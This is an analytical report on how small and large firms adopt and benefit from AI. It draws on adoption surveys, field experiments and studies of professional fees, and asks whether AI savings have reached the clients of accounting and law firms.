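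The Census Bureau probably also misses some AI use. Allen reports a November 2025 household survey in which 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs, 12% of them daily in the previous week.

The 12% is a share of all workers, so fewer than a third of AI users used it daily. According to Bonney and colleagues, the firms where workers use AI for any task also employ 41% of workers. Both figures can be right only if everybody at those firms uses it, which is very unlikely. Some managers must be unaware of what their staff do, or think it too trivial to report. So the 58% may be right as a measure of any use at all, but it is a poor guide to how many firms have changed the way they work.

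### Europe and Britain

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts only firms with at least ten staff. About 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* gives Eurostat's 2024 figures by size as 41% of large firms (250 or more staff), 21% of medium-sized ones and 11% of small ones (10 to 49). A large European firm was nearly four times as likely as a small one to use AI. In the American figures for autumn 2026, a large firm is less than twice as likely, but the years and questions differ too much to conclude that small American firms are ahead of small European ones.

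National figures for 2026 show fast growth. In Germany, 37% of firms with ten or more staff use AI, up from 26% a year earlier (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Finland, the rate rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, and was 83% among firms with at least 100 staff (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). Britain's rate doubled from 16% to 32% (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). That figure comes from 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026).

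*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms trailed larger ones in AI use in every European country it studied between 2021 and 2025. The European Commission put use among small and mid-sized firms at 42%, but it asked about AI together with "algorithmic management", software that helps schedule or monitor staff. Most of the firms using these tools called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

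### Whether small firms are catching up

Small firms are adopting AI quickly, but in the United States large firms have been adopting it at least as quickly. At the start of 2026, Willison's average adoption rate for firms with 250 or more staff was around 30%, and the same calculation for all firms gives about 18%. By October, both averages had risen by roughly a third, to 40.7% and 23.3%, and the gap had widened from about 12 percentage points to 17. The rate for all firms is close to the small-firm rate because 95% of firms have fewer than 50 staff.

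The SBA Office of Advocacy's estimate that small firms are about a year behind large firms in using AI still looks reasonable, though the gap may be longer. In October 2026, small firms had not yet reached the rate of use that large firms had eight months earlier.

Small firms now have little trouble buying AI tools. A sole trader can get the same chatbot as a bank for $20 or $30 a month, and many new firms do so almost immediately. The remaining gap in adoption probably has more to do with time, skills and the kind of work a firm does.

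Depth of use is harder to judge, because none of these sources gives the number of functions or tasks by size of firm. Even that count would tend to be higher for large firms, because they have more functions to begin with. The payment data suggest some deepening among small firms, with about 1.2 regular payers for each occasional one in 2023 and about 1.7 in 2025. JPMorganChase Institute describes spending by recent adopters as flatter than that of earlier ones, but the difference is small in percentage terms. Firms that first bought AI in 2019 raised their median spending from about $50 a month to $70 over two years, or 40%. Those that started in 2024 went from $21 to $28, or 33%.

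That second group added $7 a month, which isn't enough to pay for a second subscription, let alone for connecting AI to a firm's client records.

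## Whether small adopters gain as much as large ones

Few studies directly compare what small and large firms gain from AI. The most reliable evidence comes from experiments, which mostly cover small firms and find that some gain a lot while others do worse. Studies that include firms of all sizes tend to find larger productivity gains at the bigger ones, but they are less able to rule out other causes. A small firm that spends $30 a month on AI could still gain more than a large one. For example, a shop with no customer service has more use for a chatbot than a company that already runs a call centre.

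### Experiments on a shopping platform

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments on a large international shopping platform, where most sellers are small businesses. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to part of its service for randomly chosen customers and kept the usual service for others. In the advert experiment, it chose products at random instead of customers. Prices stayed the same. One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others consulted for it.

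| Use of AI | Sample | Usual service | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | 44,614 customers | A message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | 1.8 million customers | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | Descriptions by people, if any | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | 13.7 million customers | About 2,000 standard messages | +1.6%, could be chance |
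| Titles of Google adverts | 1.2 million products | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%, could be chance |

The platform supplied only its own estimates for the remaining two uses. AI raised the success rate in disputes over card refunds by 15%, and live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

The effect depended largely on what the AI replaced. The chatbot did so well because customers would otherwise have had no help. In a separate comparison, it sold about as much as human agents, and a chatbot that could hand difficult questions to a person sold 11.5% more than people alone. In the English-language test, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products with fewer than 50 words of text and made no difference to the others. Small sellers are more likely to have no support staff, so these results favour the view that AI gives small firms expertise they lack.

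The advert result is less encouraging, since sales and marketing is the most common business use of AI among American firms. Adverts with AI-written titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks. Fang and colleagues think the AI left out words that shoppers search for, because nobody had adapted it to online retail.

They also tested whether small sellers gained more than large ones, using three definitions of small. In the search experiment, the results were:

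| Definition of a small seller | Small sellers' sales | Other sellers' sales | Chance of so large a gap if size made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low annual sales | +3.7% | +2.2% | 57% |
| Under five years on the platform | +5.4% | +0.6% | 7% |
| Fewer than three staff accounts | +5.2% | +0.2% | 5% |

The differences by age and staff accounts fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. In the experiments on phone messages and adverts, the effect on sales didn't differ significantly by seller size under any definition of size. The chatbot and the descriptions covered only goods that the platform sold itself, so they can't be used to compare small and large sellers. Together, these results are weak evidence that small sellers gain more, and there is no sign that they gain less.

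However, these sellers did not adopt the AI themselves. The platform built the AI search and applied it to everyone's products, so a one-person shop got the same tool as a large company without paying for it or learning to use it. Small firms may do well when someone else bears the fixed cost, but the platform can later recover it through fees.

### Sales that come from a competitor

Customers who got the AI search spent more on the platform in total, so its small sellers didn't simply take sales from its large ones. The extra spending may have come from other shops instead. Each search test lasted only nine days, so some of it may also have been purchases that customers would have made later anyway. Fang and colleagues estimate that buyers who got the AI made up less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers, and accept that stronger competition could offset the gains once the whole industry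 uses AI.

Suppose ten cafés in a town each sell $300,000 a year, and one starts using AI to write better adverts. Its sales rise by $30,000, of which $25,000 comes from the other nine cafés and $5,000 is new spending. The adopter now sells $330,000 and the others about $297,000 each, so comparing them would suggest that AI raises sales by 11%. But the ten cafés together have gained only $5,000. If all of them adopt AI, the sales they take from each other cancel out, and each café's sales rise by at most $5,000, or less than 2%.

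### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which owners had to make their own decisions. The researchers used Facebook adverts to recruit 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food outlets. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen group could use WhatsApp to get help from an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others received a business training guide, which only one participant mentioned when describing later changes to the business. The trial ran in 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

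Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one measure and followed it for two months. They found no significant effect on average. However, in the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had started in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

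Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions and had to choose among them. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, which can easily lose money. The bookkeeping practice, for example, would need 32% more clients to make up for an 11% fee cut. Stronger owners found changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

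All these businesses were tiny. Even at the 95th percentile, the owner made only about $340 a month before the trial. The experiment therefore shows how AI affects better-run and worse-run small businesses, and AI would favour large firms only to the extent that they are better run.

Experiments on individual workers often find that AI helps the weaker ones most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an imaginary business problem to solve. AI improved everybody's answers and closed about three-quarters of the gap between less and more educated participants. But these participants received one problem from a fictional boss, along with all the information they needed, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to work on and which advice to ignore. A large firm may be better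 placed to get the levelling effect because its managers can choose the tasks and check the results, while an owner who works alone has nobody to stop her from acting on bad advice.

### Showing start-ups where to use AI

The 515 high-growth start-ups in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) also struggled mainly with choosing where to use AI. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading AI models, credit to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business skills. The experiment therefore tests the value of knowing how to use AI rather than of having access to it.

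The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than those that didn't, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for staff didn't change. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme after using AI to sort jobs, check that they met the rules and set its bids.

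A few very successful firms account for much of the increase in revenue, with the largest gains in the top tenth. The average can therefore rise a lot even if most firms gain nothing. If ten start-ups earn $10,000 each and one raises its revenue to $100,000, average revenue rises by 90%, though the other nine earn the same as before. An owner who reads some case studies and expects to double her sales will probably be disappointed.

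Still, the result weakens one argument that large firms gain more from AI. These start-ups didn't each need a $200,000 project to find out where AI was useful. A trade association could give thousands of members the same kind of guidance for little more than it costs to prepare, though the guidance might help an established practice less than a start-up.

Three other trials, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe experiments in advance, involve more ordinary businesses. One planned half-day AI workshops for 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms in Britain in December 2025, and uses official company records and owners' answers to measure performance. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* describes a trial of a training programme in the Czech Republic. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* measures very small firms' revenue and profit six months after their owners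 are offered a course.

### European firms and their American peers

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, finds that adopting AI raises European firms' labour productivity by 4% on average in the short run, and that medium-sized and large firms get most of the gain. It uses European Investment Bank survey data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States.

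More productive firms are more likely to use AI anyway, so the researchers used an instrument, something that influences whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection with its productivity. They matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rates as the instrument. If AI is common among a European firm's American peers, it probably suits that kind of business, however well or badly the European firm is run.

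Suppose AI is common among American printers and rare among American furniture makers, and that 40% of European printers use it, compared with 20% of European furniture makers. If the printers turn out to be 0.8% more productive than other known differences would explain, the estimated effect of adoption is

0.8% ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = 4%

The method fails if something else connects American adoption with European productivity. A worldwide boom in demand for printing could raise both. If the boom explained half of the printers' 0.8% lead, the true effect of AI would be only 2%. Firms that use AI may also use more cloud software, so some of the measured benefit could come from the software. The method could also understate the effect if American adopters win customers from their European peers. The 4% applies only to firms that adopt AI for the same reasons as their American counterparts, so it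 may not apply to a local accountant who tries a chatbot because a client recommended it.

European statistics usually define medium-sized firms as those with 50 to 249 staff, so many of the firms that gain more are still small businesses by the OECD's limit of 250 staff. The firms that gain less are closer in size to the bookkeeping practice.

Not all of the 4% productivity gain is profit. Productivity rises because each worker has more capital, such as equipment and software, which the firm has to pay for. Employment at adopting firms doesn't change in the short run, but wages rise, so workers receive part of the gain. The paper also finds that spending on software, data and training helps firms get more out of AI, and a small firm may struggle to pay for all three at once.

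### Equal percentages, unequal dollars

Even if small firms gained the full 4%, they would fall further behind in dollars per worker. American small firms produce 47% as much per worker as large ones, so if a worker at a large firm produces $200,000 a year, one at a small firm produces $94,000. A 4% gain is worth $8,000 at the large firm and $3,760 at the small one, so the gap between them grows from $106,000 to $110,240. Small firms would have to gain 8.5% to keep the gap from growing.

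A large firm can gain more money than a small one even when small firms gain more in percentage terms. Fang and colleagues divided the platform's sellers by annual sales into two groups, each with about half of all sales. AI search brought the small sellers as a group 4.1 cents more per customer and the large sellers as a group 2.4 cents more. But it takes many more small sellers to make up half of all sales. If there were nine small sellers for every large one, each large seller would gain about five times as much money as each small one.

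### Accountants who use AI

CFO Dive reports that Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT worked with a company that sells AI accounting software, analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies, and surveyed 277 accountants. They found that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and that firms finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner.

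These are large effects. If the bookkeeping practice's five staff could serve 155 clients instead of 100, the labour cost per client would fall by 35%, from $4,000 to about $2,580, compared with the cut of only a fifth assumed in the earlier example. To profit from this, the owner would have to find 55 more clients or reduce her staff.

But accountants with many clients also have more reason to buy AI, so some of the 55% difference may have existed before they adopted it. Nearly all the accountants in the survey used the partner company's software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so the survey mostly leaves out people who tried the software and gave up.

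Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software gave an answer with low confidence, while junior accountants were more likely to accept the answer and gained less from the software. This could favour a small practice whose owner checks the work herself over a large firm that leaves the checking to trainees. Choi and Xie's transaction data can't show whether it does, because they come only from small and medium-sized companies.

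### What executives report

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 executives, mostly finance chiefs, how AI had changed their firms. Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks ran the survey from November 2025 to January 2026. On average, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and expected it to add 3.0% in 2026.

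The executives also estimated AI's effect on revenue and employment, from which Baslandze and colleagues calculated its effect on revenue per worker. By this measure the gains were only 0.6% in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026. Large and small firms expected the following for 2026:

| Expected effect of AI in 2026 | Under 500 staff | 500 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as estimated directly | +3.0% | +3.1% |
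| Revenue | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Employment | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Revenue per worker, as calculated | +1.6% | +2.4% |

Small and large firms expect almost the same increase in sales. Large firms have a larger expected gain in revenue per worker mainly because they expect to employ fewer people. The calculated figures don't quite match the rows above them, probably because some executives skipped a question. Baslandze and colleagues call the 1.6% and 2.4% figures medians, but they are almost certainly averages, since together they produce the overall average of 1.8%, while the overall median is zero. That zero median means at least half the firms had no expected gain by this calculation.

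Baslandze and colleagues think executives notice improvements in daily work before they lead to higher sales. The gains that executives reported for 2025 are close to the gains calculated for 2026, which supports this explanation. But the 2026 figures are forecasts, so executives may be optimistic about both.

Lower prices could also explain part of the difference. If the bookkeeping practice served its 100 clients with four people instead of five, clients per worker would rise 25%. But if competition then pushed the fee down to $5,318, revenue per worker would rise only 11%. The owner could truthfully report a large improvement even though much of the benefit had gone to clients.

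Small firms don't appear to be held back by spending too little per person. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, or $12,500 in total, compared with $258 per employee and $300,000 in total at large firms. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training, so extra capital accounts for only about 15% of the calculated productivity gain, unlike in the European study.

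Many of these small firms are much larger than the practice. Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026) reports that the median firm in the survey had 118 staff and $46 million in revenue, whereas 95% of American employer firms have fewer than 50 staff. At most a quarter of the surveyed firms had fewer than 29 staff. An average for firms with under 500 staff therefore mostly reflects businesses that have a finance chief to answer the survey and probably someone to manage the software.

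### New firms and solo founders

Small firms could also gain as a group if AI makes it easier to start one. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million firms that registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and identified those where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, expecting people there to make better use of generative AI. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, these cells each gained about five more new firms a quarter than other cells in the same city. In total, that is around 51,000 a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China.

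The entire increase in new firms came from those with less than 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) of registered capital, and fewer large firms started up. New firms had smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were starting a business for the first time. The effect was strongest in trades such as retail and business services, where AI can do much of the daily work.

China also dropped most of its pandemic restrictions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which could have encouraged people to start businesses. Comparing places within the same city removes much of this effect, and areas with many patents unrelated to AI saw no similar surge. But reopening may have helped technology districts in particular. Cai and colleagues also couldn't observe which founders used AI, and newly registered firms may fail or earn little.

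Cai and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier concerns about the power of large firms. They cite Babina and co-authors (2024), who found that American firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by developing more products. Those investments came before ChatGPT, when using AI often meant hiring specialists, which large firms could more easily afford.

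*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examined 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new apps and other digital products. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches, and the shift was greatest in fields where teams had been the norm, such as financial technology.

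Much of the growth came from quick experiments that the founder didn't update in the following year, while teams increased their share of the highest daily rankings. The rankings depend partly on users' votes, so a team may do well because it has more friends to vote for it. A high rank also doesn't guarantee paying customers. Even so, the pattern resembles the result of the start-up trial, in which the most successful firms also gained the most.

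Existing small firms may lose from AI even if small business as a whole grows. A bookkeeper who leaves a five-person practice can now set up alone with a $30 AI subscription, and the easiest clients for her to win are those at the old practice who already know her.

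## Whether savings have reached clients' bills

A few large clients have won lower fees by pointing to AI, but most clients surveyed have noticed no saving. Hourly rates have also kept rising at large law firms and many accounting practices. This seems to count against the view that competition passes the savings from AI on to clients, though hourly rates alone are weak evidence either way.

A firm that saves time with AI can raise its hourly rate and still send a smaller bill, as in the bookkeeping example. A bill can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a client asking for less work. If a café owner pays 10% less for her accounts because nobody checks them any more, she is getting a worse service and may not have saved anything.

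### KPMG and its auditor

The client in the best-known fee cut was itself an accounting firm. Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national partnerships. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, KPMG argued that AI made the audit cheaper to do and threatened to switch auditors unless the fee fell significantly. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for the 2025 audit.

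KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough after several years to work faster. Either argument could have justified a lower fee without AI. The fee was in pounds, so part of the change in dollars may come from the exchange rate. Neither side has published how many hours the audit took, so the $59,000 cut could be more or less than Grant Thornton saved.

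KPMG is also an unusual client because it sells audits itself and knows roughly what one should cost and what AI can do. The fee it pays is a tiny part of Grant Thornton's revenue, so its bargaining power came from this knowledge and its willingness to leave, not from client concentration. A restaurant owner could also threaten to leave her accountant, but she would find it harder to say how many hours AI had saved.

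Audit fees in general haven't fallen. The Irish Times cites a survey by the data company Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, in which average fees rose in all but one of the European countries covered. Inflation and more complicated accounts could raise fees even if AI lowered them, so the averages don't rule out that some savings reached clients.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the effect of AI, using more than 310,000 résumés to measure how many AI specialists the 36 largest audit firms employed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with fees 0.9% lower, or $9,000 on a $1 million audit. The firm's clients were also 5% less likely to have to correct their accounts later, and its accounting staff was 7.1% smaller after four years.

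Staff numbers fell much more than fees, which suggests that the firms kept a good part of the saving. But they also had to pay the AI specialists, and clients got better audits. The study covers the years before generative AI, when firms were building their own systems, so cheaper tools could affect fees differently.

### Fees at small accounting practices

The evidence on smaller practices is mostly about rates. Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants of more than 1,000 firms, most with less than $5 million in client fees. Their median hourly rate rose by nearly 7% over two years to $170. That is close to inflation, so an hour of an accountant's time cost about the same in real terms.

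The survey figure doesn't show whether the accountants needed fewer hours. Sergio de la Fe, a partner at the accounting firm RSM US, gave Bloomberg Government the example of a tax report that used to take 20 hours and might take 10 with AI, including the time to check it. At $170 an hour, the bill would fall from $3,400 to $1,700. To keep the bill at $3,400, the firm would have to charge $340 an hour or agree on a fixed fee with the client. De la Fe said RSM would be able to cut prices in some areas but not others.

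The firms also want to recover what they spend on AI. RSM plans to invest $1 billion over three years, and more than 90% of the firms in the survey planned to spend more on technology. Rob Fisher, who runs KPMG's advisory business in the United States, said firms often can't assign the cost of AI tools to individual projects, and he wants to charge for the value of the work. KPMG therefore has reasons to resist when its clients cite AI to ask for lower fees, even though it made the same argument as a client.

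### Rising rates at large law firms

Law has the most data on prices, nearly all of it from companies that sell software to lawyers or their clients. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) covers 184 American law firms. In 2025 they raised the rates agreed with clients by 7.3% on average, more than twice the rate of inflation. Their technology spending rose by 9.7% and their profits by about 13%. Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the revenue increase partly to record growth in billing rates.

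Revenue can rise because firms do more work as well as because they charge more, but these figures make it unlikely that clients as a group are getting most of the gain. If AI had cut the hours needed for existing work and firms had passed on the saving, revenue could have risen this fast only if clients had ordered a great deal of new work.

AI can also save a law firm time without reducing clients' bills. In the Thomson Reuters data, clients pay for only about 86% of the value of the time that associates (junior lawyers) record. Firms write off the rest, often because the work took too long. If an associate spends 100 hours on a case and the client pays for 86, AI could remove the 14 unpaid hours without changing the bill, and the associate could spend them on another case.

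There are some signs of lower prices. Associates' rates at firms ranked 151st to 200th by revenue fell from $434 an hour to $390, according to ComplexDiscovery's *One benchmark, three directions* (2026), which cites Wolters Kluwer's *LegalVIEW Insights Volume 2026-2* (2026). Wolters Kluwer used a database of more than $230 billion in legal invoices and compared the same mix of clients in both periods, so the fall doesn't come from new clients with cheaper work. It lists staff turnover, harder bargaining and AI as possible causes, but the invoices can't be used to tell which of them was responsible.

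In the same data, rates for drafting and reviewing documents on information technology matters fell by 2.1%, while rates for information technology matters as a whole rose by 14.5%. Wolters Kluwer associates this drafting and review work with generative AI. The pattern is consistent with clients paying less for work that AI does well, but the fall is small and the figures cover only the first three months of 2026. Many firms' new rates appear on invoices later in the year. In 2025, overall rate growth was 3.5% after the first quarter and 5.6% by December.

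### Why clients moved to cheaper law firms

Many corporate clients have tried to reduce their costs by changing law firms. The Thomson Reuters report divides its firms into the 100 largest in the country by revenue, the next 100, and midsize firms below them. In the second half of 2025, hours worked grew by nearly 5% at midsize firms and by less than 2% at the top 100. For much of the year the top 100 had lost work. Even the midsize firms are far larger than a typical local practice, so their growth isn't evidence that small businesses gained.

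AI doesn't seem to have been the cause. Thomson Reuters attributes the growth in legal work to tariffs, new regulation and political upheaval. Companies' legal budgets were barely growing at the time, and lawyers at the top 100 firms charged over $1,000 an hour on average, compared with about $600 elsewhere, so a company could get more work done for the same money by moving it to a firm outside the top 100. AI may have helped indirectly if it let a midsize firm take on a case that used to need a large team, but the report has no data on this. It also cites research showing that more than 80% of senior in-house lawyers did not require their law firms to use AI.

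Thomson Reuters says that because of this shift, clients paid less per hour on average in 2025 than in 2024, even though the average firm raised its rates. The growth figures look too small to explain that. Suppose clients buy 60 hours from expensive firms at $1,000 and 40 from cheaper firms at $600, an average of $840. If all rates then rise by 7.3%, the average stays at $840 only if the expensive firms' share of hours falls from 60% to about 46%. If hours at the cheaper firms grow by 5% and hours at the expensive firms don't change, that share falls only to 59%, and the average price rises to about $896.

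Clients may have moved work to firms outside the sample, or given more of it to junior staff. The claim about hourly spending comes from a separate Thomson Reuters study, which may cover different clients. A company that switches from a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour to one who charges $600 also saves money, even if neither firm passes on a gain from AI.

Another set of invoices, from LexisNexis's CounselLink, seems to show the opposite trend. ComplexDiscovery reports that firms with 750 or more lawyers take over half of corporate legal spending in that data, and that the largest firms' share is growing. Both trends can be real, because a firm whose rates rise quickly can increase its share of spending while its share of hours falls.

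### What companies' own lawyers have noticed

The Association of Corporate Counsel and the legal software company Everlaw surveyed 657 in-house lawyers and other legal staff in 30 countries in 2025. The results are in Everlaw's *Generative AI’s Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments*. Respondents could choose more than one answer when asked what they had saved through their outside law firms' use of AI:

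| Saving noticed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None yet | 59% |
| Faster work | 20% |
| Fewer billed hours for some tasks | 13% |
| Lower total cost than similar past cases | 7% |
| Flat fees or other new pricing linked to AI | 6% |
| Not sure | 15% |

Only the 7% is direct evidence of a smaller total bill. Nearly twice as many respondents had noticed fewer hours for certain tasks, but their total bills may not have fallen if firms spent the time on something else or charged more for the remaining hours.

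However, the survey measures savings that clients noticed, which may differ from the savings they received. Another 59% of respondents didn't know whether their law firms used AI on their cases. If a firm used AI without telling its client and billed eight hours instead of ten, the client might well have attributed the lower bill to an easy case.

Of the 59% who had seen no savings, 63% said this was because it was too early, 58% because law firms hadn't adjusted their prices, and 43% because clients hadn't pushed for it. Brown (2025), in *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real*, reports the 58% as if it applied to everyone in the survey, but it is about 34% of all respondents.

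Many in-house lawyers would rather do the work themselves. In the 2025 survey, 64% expected AI to reduce their reliance on outside firms for routine work. Everlaw surveyed 300 in-house professionals in the United States for its *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), and 54% of teams that use law firms said they were already sending out less work because of AI. The move to in-house work began long before AI. Brown cites figures showing that the number of in-house lawyers in the United States grew from 78,000 in 2008 to 145,000 in 2024.

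When companies do the easy legal work themselves, the average price of the work they still buy goes up. Suppose a company sends out 100 simple contracts at $500 each and 10 difficult ones at $5,000 each, for an average of about $909. If it starts using AI to write the simple ones itself, its spending on outside lawyers falls by half, but the average price per contract rises to $5,000 even though no law firm has changed its fees. Some of the recent growth in average legal rates could come from this kind of shift, though Wolters Kluwer reports separate figures for each type of work, which reduces this distortion.

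Big companies have become more insistent since the 2025 survey. In September, LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi were questioning their law firms' bills. Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026) describes a London event in November at which James Kachel, chief lawyer of the catering company Compass Group, said the company's legal costs on acquisitions hadn't fallen far enough. Fiona Day of Lloyds Banking Group said the bank now asks its law firms whether they use AI and what that saves.

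Compass and Lloyds are valuable clients with a choice of law firms, so according to bargaining theory they should be among the first to share the gain. Kachel was still complaining in late 2026, which is fairly strong evidence that bargaining power alone hasn't been enough. The client also needs to know how much the firm has saved. Companies may be losing patience. Above the Law's *Corporate Legal Departments Are Done Subsidizing Biglaw’s Business Model* (2026) reports that the share of legal departments expecting to spend more on outside lawyers fell from 58% to 37% in a year.

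### The slow decline of hourly billing

Legal Futures' *General counsel see lower bills as main benefit of AI* reports a Deloitte survey of more than 100 heads of legal departments at global companies. They said 72% of their outside legal work was billed by the hour and expected this share to fall to 44% within two to three years. Of those surveyed, 78% considered cost reduction the most important benefit of law firms' AI, but only 4% had directly experienced any benefit. Most said their law firms rarely or never raised the subject.

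That forecast implies a very quick change. According to Thomson Reuters, 90% of legal spending goes through standard hourly billing. Its report describes a standoff in which clients want law firms to propose new kinds of fees, while the firms complain that clients convert every proposal back into an hourly rate. A client who divides a $50,000 fixed fee by last year's 100 hours gets $500 an hour. If the work now takes 50 hours, the firm is earning $1,000 an hour, and the client can't find this out without asking how long the work took.

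Moving away from hourly billing therefore doesn't mean that clients pay less, because under a fixed fee the firm keeps the saving until renewal. Clients who want to benefit from AI may be better off with hourly bills for now, as long as the firm doesn't raise its rate or find other things to charge for.

### Households and small businesses

*Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) provides the best evidence on smaller law firms. The payments company 8am compared bills from the first half of 2026 with those from a year earlier at more than 60,000 firms, mostly in the United States. 8am classes firms with 11 or more employees as large. Small law firms typically serve individuals, families and small businesses, according to 8am's *Small Law Firm Billing Trends*.

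Hourly rates rose by 4.3% at firms with six to ten employees and didn't change at the other three sizes of firm. Yet firms of every size earned 3% to 5% more per billed hour, so an hour of legal work didn't get cheaper for clients. Firms may have given fewer discounts, or senior lawyers may have done more of the billed work.

Firms also billed for more of the time they recorded. At the large firms in this data, the billed share of recorded time rose from 44% to 49%, and billed hours rose by nearly 12% even though lawyers recorded slightly fewer hours. If AI made these lawyers faster, clients as a group were still not billed for fewer hours. But the firms may have had more clients in 2026, so the increase doesn't show that any one client's bill went up.

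AI could lead to more billed time. LegalReader describes small charges for tasks such as quick email updates, possibly because AI tools now record everything lawyers do, including five-minute emails they used to forget. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) finds that the share of the working day lawyers recorded as billable rose from 28% in 2016 to 39% in 2025, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, projects 42% for 2026. Most of that increase came before generative AI, so better record-keeping probably explains much of it.

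Few small firms say they have changed their prices because of AI. In Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had made no change, compared with 46% of the largest firms. Large firms are more likely to have corporate clients who ask about AI, which may explain the difference. The survey doesn't show whether the firms that changed their prices lowered them.

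Small American firms have not moved towards flat fees either. In 8am's data, the share of invoices with a flat fee fell from 16% to 15%. The share depends mostly on the type of work, and was 87.7% at firms that handle traffic offences and 2.8% in family law. Clients can therefore usually compare total prices before hiring a lawyer for a traffic offence, but usually not for a divorce.

British and Irish firms appear to use flat fees much more often. According to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), fixed or flat fees account for 53% of their matters (individual cases or jobs). Part of the gap may arise because this figure counts matters instead of invoices. Suppose a firm has ten matters, five on flat fees with one invoice each and five on hourly rates with six monthly invoices each. Flat fees would cover half of its matters but only 5 of its 35 invoices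 (14%).

Large companies are more likely than households to ask for a share of the saving. In the Everlaw survey, 28% of companies with at least $10 billion in revenue encouraged their law firms to use AI, compared with 15% of those with less than $1 billion. The largest companies were also much more likely to put this in written guidelines. A household that needs a single will or divorce has no future work to offer in exchange for a discount. It depends on other clients shopping around to bring prices down, and the 8am data show little sign that prices have fallen as a result yet.

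### Discounts in consulting

The clearest report of price cuts comes from consulting. In Accounting Today's *PwC's AI chief*, Dan Priest of PwC says the firm lowered some prices after clients asked for their "fair share" of the savings from AI. For example, he estimates that AI has made technology consultants about 30% more efficient at systems integration (connecting a company's software so that it works together), and says the gains went largely into discounts at first.

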